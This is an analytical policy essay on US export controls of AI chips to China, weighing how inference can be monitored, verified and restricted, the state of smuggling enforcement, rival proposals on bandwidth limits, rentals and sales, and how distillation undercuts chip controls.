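Customers who buy answers through an API are harder to track than those who rent chips. They may send thousands of short requests an hour, often from another company's software. Ansari points out in a September paper on inference that a request can come from one country and go to a provider based in a second, whose data centre is in a third and uses chips from a fourth. Providers may also keep records only briefly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Keeping more detailed records for longer would help investigators, but Ansari thinks that monitoring individual requests would be legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

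Checks on customers also reach only part of China's supply. Rented chips make up a little over a third of the total that Zakaria estimated for ChinaTalk. A company that uses its own Huawei chips in Shanghai has no foreign provider to identify it, and its chips have no American location software.

### Recognising the workload

A provider can often tell what kind of work a chip is doing without reading the customer's data. Ansari's April paper cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network traffic, and processor and memory use. But the customers were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people who are. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

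The same measurements should help distinguish pre-training from inference, since pre-training keeps every processor and the whole network busy, while decode mainly uses memory. But they can't show what the inference is for. A chip generating rollouts for the next model does the same work as one answering customers, so an observer would have to see where the text goes to tell the two apart.

Power use is easier to measure from a distance but reveals less. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, a negligible load on a national grid. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws enough power to be noticeable, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. Neither method can distinguish AI from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

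#### Chips that record or limit their own use

Future chips could keep a record of their work or refuse to exceed an allowance. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks in the processor would each hold an allowance that shrinks with use. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case would watch everything going in and out of the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down, and nobody has published a measurement of that cost.
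- Manufacturers could adapt the counters that an H100 already has for arithmetic, memory access, link traffic and power. This is the cheapest option and the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware.

Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Chips already in use would not change, so the hardware could not affect China's current stock.

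Most of these proposals would count arithmetic operations, which suits training better than inference. An H100 that trains at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 396 trillion operations a second. When the same chip generates text for one user with the 70 GB model from the earlier examples, it performs about 6.7 trillion. A limit on operations would therefore take about 60 times as long to reach when serving that user as when training. Large batches narrow the difference, but a counter meant for inference should also record how much data the chip reads from memory.

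### How ready are the tools for governing inference?

Ansari's September paper rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already sells or uses the technical parts. These 15 include counting the tokens in each request, logging which customer sent it, limiting how many requests a customer can send, and cutting off access. Two more could be ready in two to three years, and two need five to ten years of research. The last, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative.

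The paper then rates each tool by the kind of user it would work against. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the system itself, 17 are inadequate and the other three help only in part. Most of the tools are part of the provider's platform, which a state with its own chips doesn't need.

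The three partial exceptions are secure hardware that proves which model is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on the number of requests. Ansari gives request limits some credit because a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. That seems too generous in China's case, since a Chinese company can serve Chinese users from its own data centres.

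The ratings are rough. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person checked only seven of the 20. The two agreed exactly on five. They differed slightly on the other two, and the second rater was more cautious both times. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it, where 1 is perfect agreement. Seven items are too few for either number to mean much.

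The evidence comes mainly from the documentation of four American providers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. "Deployable" means only that a commercial product exists. For example, Ansari rates monitoring inference across data centres as deployable, but the providers' records show which region handled a request, not which chip. The finding about states is more convincing than the count of 15, because it follows from who controls the hardware and would hold even if a few ratings changed.

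The April paper used the same four-point scale for 20 hardware tools. Some of them do similar jobs to the tools for inference:

| Job | Hardware tools, April 2026 | Inference tools, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording how much a customer uses | Deployable, from billing records | Deployable, from token counts |
| Identifying the customer | Near-term, with ownership checks | Deployable, but only as account identity and request logs |
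| Classifying the work | Deployable if the customer cooperates, otherwise near-term | Near-term |
| Measuring power | Deployable for finding large sites | Speculative for single requests |
| Proving what the hardware did | Requires research | Requires research |

The contrast between training and inference is clearest in power monitoring, which is among the easiest ways to find a large cluster but among the hardest ways to learn anything about a single request. Both papers also rate the tools that don't need the operator's cooperation as the least mature. The September paper therefore leaves much of the problem of capable states to hardware and export controls.

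### How well does enforcement work now?

US authorities have mostly discovered diverted chips after they reached China. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). This is probably the same case as the one in earlier reports about executives of the server maker Supermicro, which gave a figure of $2.6 billion. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster or several thousand copies of a model.

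BIS has few people to prevent such cases. According to CNAS's 2025 study of smuggling, the agency had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. BIS may have added staff since, but the remote access rule has also given it more to do.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's president and chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that, "regretfully", he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced AI chips had been smuggled to China.

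Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. He blamed a supply chain in which chips pass from Nvidia's customers to their customers and beyond. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board about a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. That is a reason for caution about controls that rely on sellers to investigate their own customers.

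In his opening statement, Scott complained of smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). These are all failures to track chips or customers, whether the chips are used for training or inference, and better tools for recognising inference would not have prevented any of them.

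## Should the controls be redesigned around inference?

US rules sort AI chips mainly by arithmetic speed, although memory matters at least as much when a model writes long answers. Some researchers and companies want BIS to restrict chips based on memory too. Others want to keep selling China chips that mainly run models, or to rent them out instead. Some critics reject counting computing power altogether. These groups disagree about both the facts and the purpose of the controls.

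### Restricting inference chips too

In April 2025 Chinese companies had about 1.3 million H20s on order, worth $16 billion. IFP argued that restricting only training chips no longer worked, because developers now use inference to build frontier models through synthetic data and reinforcement learning. It offered BIS two possible rules. One would reuse existing definitions to restrict every data-centre AI chip packaged with the kinds of HBM that already need a licence when sold separately. The other would add memory bandwidth to the control list alongside TPP and performance density, with a limit that BIS could choose and later adjust.

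IFP also argued that a ban would cost Nvidia little, because Nvidia could sell every chip it made and would use the H20s' factory capacity to make chips for American and allied buyers. Nvidia's later results fit this. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 103% in autumn 2026. Licensed sales to China contributed $2.4 billion that quarter, and Nvidia expects none in the next.

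Somala adds that delay does more harm with inference chips because old ones stay useful for longer. By his figures, arithmetic speed triples every two years, while memory bandwidth grows only 1.6 times in the same period. A four-year-old chip would then have 11% of a new chip's arithmetic speed but 39% of its bandwidth. Nvidia's bandwidth has since grown faster than that. The Rubin has about six times the bandwidth of the H100, which came out four years earlier, so the H100 has only about 17% of the Rubin's bandwidth. China's stock of chips is ageing faster than Somala expected, though it can still do useful work.

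Somala's claim about efficiency is weaker. He writes that a country with a fifteenth of the hardware could do twice as much inference if it ran models 30 times as efficiently, and he cites DeepSeek's R1, which cost about 1/27 as much to run as OpenAI's o1. But a difference between two models doesn't establish a difference between two countries, and American developers can use the methods that DeepSeek published.

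Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) praised the new licence requirement for the H20 but did not propose a bandwidth limit. Its argument is mostly about training, and its proposals concern the number of chips and who can use them. The AI Diffusion Rule let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit. It also wanted countries at high risk of chip smuggling to act against it or against Chinese remote access before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially if they had fewer chips.

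None of the three seems to have changed its position. After the government began requiring licences for the H20, IFP added a note saying that its call for an immediate halt was no longer necessary but that it still wanted a rule on inference chips. The government later began granting those licences, the kind of reversal that a published limit would make harder. The government also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic had supported, but Triolo's early 2026 essay *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* still describes the company as a supporter of export controls.

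The main difficulty for all of these proposals is that the chips used to generate rollouts are also used to answer customers' questions. A rule that keeps the chips from AI developers in China would also deny them to everyone else there.

### Keeping the line at frontier development

Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, develops this objection into a case for selling inference chips, though he isn't sure that it outweighs the case against:

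1. The United States has told China since 2022 that it wants to restrict frontier AI, not economic growth. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said in Beijing in 2024 that America was not focused on "containing or holding back China".
2. China has planned accordingly. It wants to use AI throughout its economy, which takes a lot of inference but few frontier training chips.
3. A ban on the H20 would suggest to Beijing that its economy was now the target, and that restrictions on API access or electrical equipment might follow.
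4. Beijing is already doing most of what it can to compete economically, so it might respond in other ways, such as by restricting minerals, sabotaging American projects or moving sooner against Taiwan.
5. The United States is ahead, so it has more to lose from upsetting the current situation.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gave a technical reason for a similar line. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that these totals matter less than whether one Chinese lab can gather enough chips for a frontier training run. On this view, H20s used to answer shoppers' questions are harmless. That is reasonable for pre-training, but less so for reinforcement learning, because chips in many places can generate rollouts for the same model.

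US policy was never quite as narrow as Leicht describes. BIS named "deployment" as a concern in 2023 and referred to "training or running" advanced models in November 2026. The evidence on retaliation is mixed. Triolo blames US chip controls for China's licensing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and missile guidance. But China introduced that licensing on 4 April 2025, five days before the US government demanded licences for the H20, so it can't have been a response to that demand.

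Beijing's behaviour since then is harder to reconcile with Leicht's argument. A government that saw the loss of American inference chips as an attack on its economy would probably not keep hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing may still object to a US ban while choosing not to buy, because a ban would take that choice away.

#### The commercial case

Nvidia and some US officials have a different reason for supporting sales to China. According to Triolo, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang pointed out that nearly half of the world's AI developers are in China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts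 H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Triolo, a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on technology policy, wants a sliding scale. BIS would restrict only the newest chips, starting with Nvidia's Rubin or even its successor, and allow exports of older ones as the technology advanced. This would be easier to keep up to date than fixed limits, but it would allow exports of a lot of inference capacity, including Nvidia's B200. That chip, from the generation before Rubin, has twice the H20's memory bandwidth and about 15 times its TPP.

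Nvidia has changed its position in practice by no longer shipping licensed chips to China. Huang resigned in November 2026, and his interim successor, Colette Kress, did not explain why the shipments had stopped, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls.

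The US government still wants both to protect security and to sell American technology abroad. In its press release on the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the United States was committed to "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

### Renting instead of selling

Renting American chips to Chinese customers looks like a compromise. The chips would stay in data centres outside China, and the United States could have access cut off within days if relations worsened, whereas an H20 chip in Shanghai will work for years.

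Leicht likes the idea but doubts that it would reassure Beijing, since no government wants its economy to depend on computers that a rival can switch off. Renting appeals to Washington because the US would keep the power to cut off access.

Renting chips also gives less control over AI development than it seems to, because the threat of a cut-off is much weaker against a developer training its next model than against an ordinary business. A business running a chatbot needs the chips every day and would be hurt immediately by losing them, while a developer making synthetic training data needs them only until the data is finished and keeps the data after losing access.

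US policy now falls in between. Large rentals of listed chips need a licence, but rentals of H20s apparently don't, which is close to the version Leicht discusses.

### Is compute the wrong thing to control?

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that how dangerous an AI system is doesn't depend mainly on the computing power that went into it. Ukraine's military uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, running on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset from China, is used to train a model to find radar and missile parts in images of American and allied warships. None of this requires a frontier model, and no plausible chip limit would prevent it.

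Gupta and Reddie also think that counting compute makes policy unstable. The government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so officials could relax the limits for commercial reasons without showing that the danger had fallen. One of their examples is the approval of H200 sales in December 2025. They would instead define weaponised AI by its effects, to cover AI that someone deliberately uses to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict, and AI that could immediately do so. Regularly updated tests would measure how close systems come to meeting this definition.

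Gupta and Reddie's examples show that chip controls can't stop small military models, but they don't show that large models add nothing. A model that recognises warships can't break into a computer network, and AISI found that the longer hacking tasks take millions of tokens. An effects-based definition is also hard to apply at the border, because an official deciding on a shipment of H200s can't test what the buyer will run on them. Gupta and Reddie would still use thresholds, but would set and update them with their tests.

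Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the many proposed laws that cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. He says these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were clearly at the frontier. He would instead regulate the companies that build frontier models, including everything they build. His proposal is for American developers, but BIS already does something similar when it looks at where a customer's parent company is headquartered. Applying this approach to exports would make it less important whether a chip is for training or inference, but it would also make shell companies more useful for avoiding the rules.

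### What are the controls for?

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different aims:

| Position | Aim it needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict inference chips (IFP, Anthropic) | Delay China's frontier models | A shortage of inference chips slows the next model |
| Restrict inference chips soon (Somala) | Delay frontier models and limit use across the economy | Limiting wider use is worth the cost to civilians |
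| Restrict only frontier development (Leicht) | Delay frontier models without attacking China's economy | Chips for running models add little to frontier development |
| Sell older chips (Huang, Sacks, Triolo) | Preserve US sales and influence | Sales keep Chinese companies on US technology |
| Rent chips | Earn money and keep the power to stop | Access matters more than what customers keep |
| Control dangerous uses (Gupta and Reddie) | Limit military use | Officials can detect dangerous uses in time |

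Somala is unusually open about wanting to limit the wider use of AI in China. He writes that restricting the H20 would slow China in both developing and spreading AI. IFP also mentions deployment, but its main concern is frontier models and their military uses.

Official documents mix several of these aims. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions intended to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". China has far less compute than the United States, so this aim alone would allow much larger sales. Morrison Foerster describes the long-term purpose of US chip controls more broadly, as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get to develop and deploy frontier models for military and civilian purposes.

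#### The cost to civilian users

If the goal is to delay frontier models or limit military use, the loss of civilian use is a side effect that could be large. Chinese companies had 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 194,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.6 million. At the rate Corvino assumed for Chinese services, with chips busy 55% of the time, an H100 can complete about one agent task of 10 million tokens a day. Those H20s could therefore have completed roughly 200,000 to 1.6 million such tasks a day, depending on whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth was the limit.

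People who only chat with a model would notice little, because serving hundreds of millions of them takes relatively few chips. The losses would fall on businesses that use agents to write software, process claims or do research. Chinese officials want AI integrated into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to Triolo, so these losses would grow.

A general shortage is also a poor way to limit military use. If the Chinese military needed 10,000 H100s, that would be less than 0.4% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria estimated for China. Even if the controls had halved that supply, the government could have fully supplied the military and left the shortage to everyone else. It could favour its leading AI developers in the same way, and it has already tried to reserve imported H200s for training. To delay frontier models, a limit on deployment would have to be severe enough to outweigh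 this preferential allocation, and civilian users would be affected first.

The costs to the United States are easier to see but also uncertain. Triolo cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls impose significant costs on the American companies that make the restricted technology. Nvidia has been able to replace Chinese customers, but makers of chipmaking equipment may find that harder.

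### Do sales keep China dependent on US technology?

Leicht gives the best version of the dependence argument, which is that Chinese companies running their models on Nvidia chips have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's, so China takes longer to develop chips and software that work well together. He thinks that delay might be worth giving China a few years of extra inference. He also accepts that China will expand its chip production whatever the United States sells.

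The evidence suggests that chip sales to China do little to hold back Huawei's production in the short term. Huawei's output depends mainly on how much HBM it can get, and Chinese companies want more chips than it can supply. While that is true, an imported H20 adds to China's total chip supply instead of replacing an Ascend. IFP similarly concluded in 2025 that Huawei could not offer comparable chips "in sufficient quantities". US regulations let officials treat a control as ineffective if foreign suppliers can do so.

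Huawei also expanded while the H20 was freely available, so H20 sales were not enough to discourage it. Somala reported that, before Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, Huawei planned to make about 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. The restrictions may not have caused this increase, because Huawei was already expanding and had stockpiled foreign memory.

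In the longer term, more domestic demand could help Huawei and smaller Chinese designers pay for research and persuade developers to write software for their chips. Triolo thinks US controls have already sped this up. The Chinese government seems to agree that imports slow the process, since it has restricted purchases of the H200 to reduce dependence. That supports the argument Sacks and Huang made, but it also shows a weakness in it, because Beijing can tell companies not to buy American chips if it thinks buying them creates dependence.

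#### Freeing other chips

Selling inference chips can also help China train models. If a company moves its chatbot from H100s to H20s, it can use the H100s for training. One H20 can replace about 1.2 H100s when processing long texts, where memory bandwidth is the limit, but may replace only 0.15 in a busy service with short conversations.

The number of chips freed for training can't exceed the number of good training chips currently running models. Corvino estimated that all of China's inference needed about 431,000 H100-equivalents, including idle time, and H20s and Ascends were already doing some of that work. So 1.3 million H20s could not have freed close to 1.6 million H100s for training. They might have freed tens or hundreds of thousands, which is still enough for several large training clusters. Freed Ascends would help less because Chinese chips are only beginning to handle training.

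Leicht worries more about Huawei's exports. Each H20 in China could eventually free a comparable Huawei chip for sale abroad, where it would compete with American technology. This matters to an administration that wants the world to use American AI. But Huawei is unlikely to export large numbers of chips while Chinese customers are short of them, so the effect would come once its supply of memory improves.

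Sales to China in 2026 would probably add more to its computing power than they would take from Huawei. The dependence argument would be stronger if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell.

### Five designs applied to four cases

The proposals reduce to five designs. IFP did not give a number for its bandwidth limit, so the number here is only an illustration.

- **Bandwidth limit:** BIS refuses exports to China of any data-centre AI chip with a DRAM bandwidth of at least 3,000 gigabytes a second.
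- **Cap on total compute:** companies can sell China any chip until the year's sales reach a set total TPP.
- **Rental limit:** a foreign data centre needs a licence to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of listed chips, as under the November 2026 rule.
- **Location condition:** every listed chip that leaves the United States must regularly prove where it is.
- **Limit on model access:** American developers may not give Chinese companies the weights of their best models, or large-scale access through an API.

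| Design | H20 | H200 | Nvidia Groq 3 LPU, with on-chip memory | 500 H100s rented in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limit | Blocks sales to China | Blocks sales to China | Misses it, though its TPP puts it on the control list | Misses them |
| Cap on total compute | Counts it as 0.15 of an H200 | Counts it in full | Counts it as 0.62 of an H200 | Misses them unless the cap includes rentals |
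| Rental limit | Misses it | Applies above 758 chips | Applies above about 1,220 chips | Misses them, at 7.9 million TPP |
| Location condition | Misses it because it isn't on the list | Can reveal a smuggled chip | Can reveal a smuggled chip | Misses them because they are where they should be |
| Limit on model access | Doesn't affect the sale | Doesn't affect the sale | Doesn't affect the sale | Doesn't affect the rental |

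#### Memory bandwidth

A bandwidth limit is the only design that reliably blocks the H20. It would also block some chips used for weather forecasting and engineering simulations, which often depend on memory bandwidth too. IFP's alternative, a ban on AI chips packaged with HBM, gives the same results in all four cases but leaves less room to adjust the limit.

Neither version covers chips with ordinary graphics memory. A card with sixteen GDDR7 memory chips, each supplying 128 gigabytes a second, has a bandwidth of about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so two such cards have the bandwidth of an H20. A company could therefore replace one forbidden chip with two permitted ones, as buyers could do to match a forbidden chip's arithmetic speed before BIS added a limit on performance density.

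Counting on-chip memory would cover the LPU, but it could also cover ordinary computers, whose processors have small, very fast memories called caches. A desktop processor with 16 cores that each read 64 bytes per cycle, at 5 billion cycles a second, has a cache bandwidth of about 5,100 gigabytes a second, which is more than the H20's bandwidth to its HBM. BIS would need a separate, much higher limit for on-chip memory, or a definition restricted to AI chips that store a model's parameters there.

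#### A cap on the total

A cap lets companies decide which chips to sell, and the unit it is measured in affects that choice. A cap of one billion TPP would allow about 63,000 H200s or 422,000 H20s, and the H20s would have 5.6 times the combined memory bandwidth. A company that wanted chips for inference would choose H20s, so the cap would limit training much more than deployment. If BIS measured the cap in memory bandwidth instead, 1.2 H20s would count the same as one H200.

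A cap also restricts harmless buyers. A hospital that applies in November might get nothing because an internet company used up the allowance in March. BIS could reserve part of the allowance for such buyers, but it would then have to check that they didn't pass the chips on. Leicht adds that Beijing would see a cap on total compute as a limit on its economic growth, however Washington described it.

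#### Customers and locations

The rental limit would apply to the 500 H100s if BIS lowered the threshold below 7.9 million TPP. At Corvino's rate, that cluster could complete about 530 agent tasks a day, each using 10 million tokens, so leaving it out of the limit matters little unless one company rents many such clusters. A lower threshold would also affect a larger number of ordinary businesses, such as a Chinese airline running customer service for foreign passengers. It still wouldn't cover H20s, because the rule applies only to chips on the control list. Adding a bandwidth limit to that list would therefore improve the rental rule as well.

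Customer checks can also apply to chips sold to China. The January 2026 rule requires the facility that receives them to manage and limit what its cloud customers do, including training and inference, so that unauthorised users don't get access. US officials can't easily check whether facilities in China comply.

Location conditions help with smuggling, which could be a large part of the problem, but not with legal sales or rentals. AIAIAI.FYI, citing SemiAnalysis data, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be roughly a million H100s, well above the central estimates by Zakaria and Epoch AI. But a strict location condition could penalise honest owners who keep chips offline for security or have poor connections.

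IFP would encourage location technology by easing restrictions on chips that can report their location in countries where smuggling is common. That could burden honest buyers less than a ban, but the reward would have to be large enough to motivate chip makers.

#### Access to models

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security has since mostly repealed, controlled the weights of some unpublished models. Anthropic supported controls on certain weights. Such controls could stop an American company from giving its best model to a Chinese partner, but they don't affect Chinese models or published American ones, both of which can run on any chip in the table.

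Publishing an open model that is better than anything China has gives Chinese companies a capability they could not yet train themselves, and they need only inference chips to use it. Somala wants the government to consider this before American developers publish their best models. But restricting publication would also keep those models from researchers and small companies everywhere, including in the United States.

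### Distillation gets around chip controls

A Chinese developer can also learn from an American model without having its weights, by distilling it. If each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax extracted from Claude included a 1,000-token answer, the answers totaled 13 billion tokens, which 758 H100s could generate in less than a day at Corvino's rate. Answers ten times as long would take about nine days.

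None of the four hardware designs would stop this. The chips belong to the American developer or its cloud provider, stay where they are and run a model that the developer chose to sell. The computing involved is also too small for a rental limit to help much, even if BIS counted API access as renting. Only a limit on model access applies directly, and it is hard to enforce against a customer who uses many accounts or buys through another company. A strict version would also shut out ordinary Chinese users, most of whom have no plans to train a model.

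To use distillation, the Chinese developer needs a reasonably good model to start with, compute to train it, and continued access to a better one. The trained model may also copy the better model's answers without learning to handle harder problems. But distillation can save the developer much of the inference it would otherwise need for rollouts and synthetic data, which weakens IFP's argument that a shortage of inference chips would delay the next Chinese model.

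A company that has copied an American model's ability to write software through distillation still needs chips to run the copy, and it can't run a million agents without the hardware for them. As distillation gets easier, chip controls do less to keep China from acquiring advanced AI and more to limit how widely China can use it.
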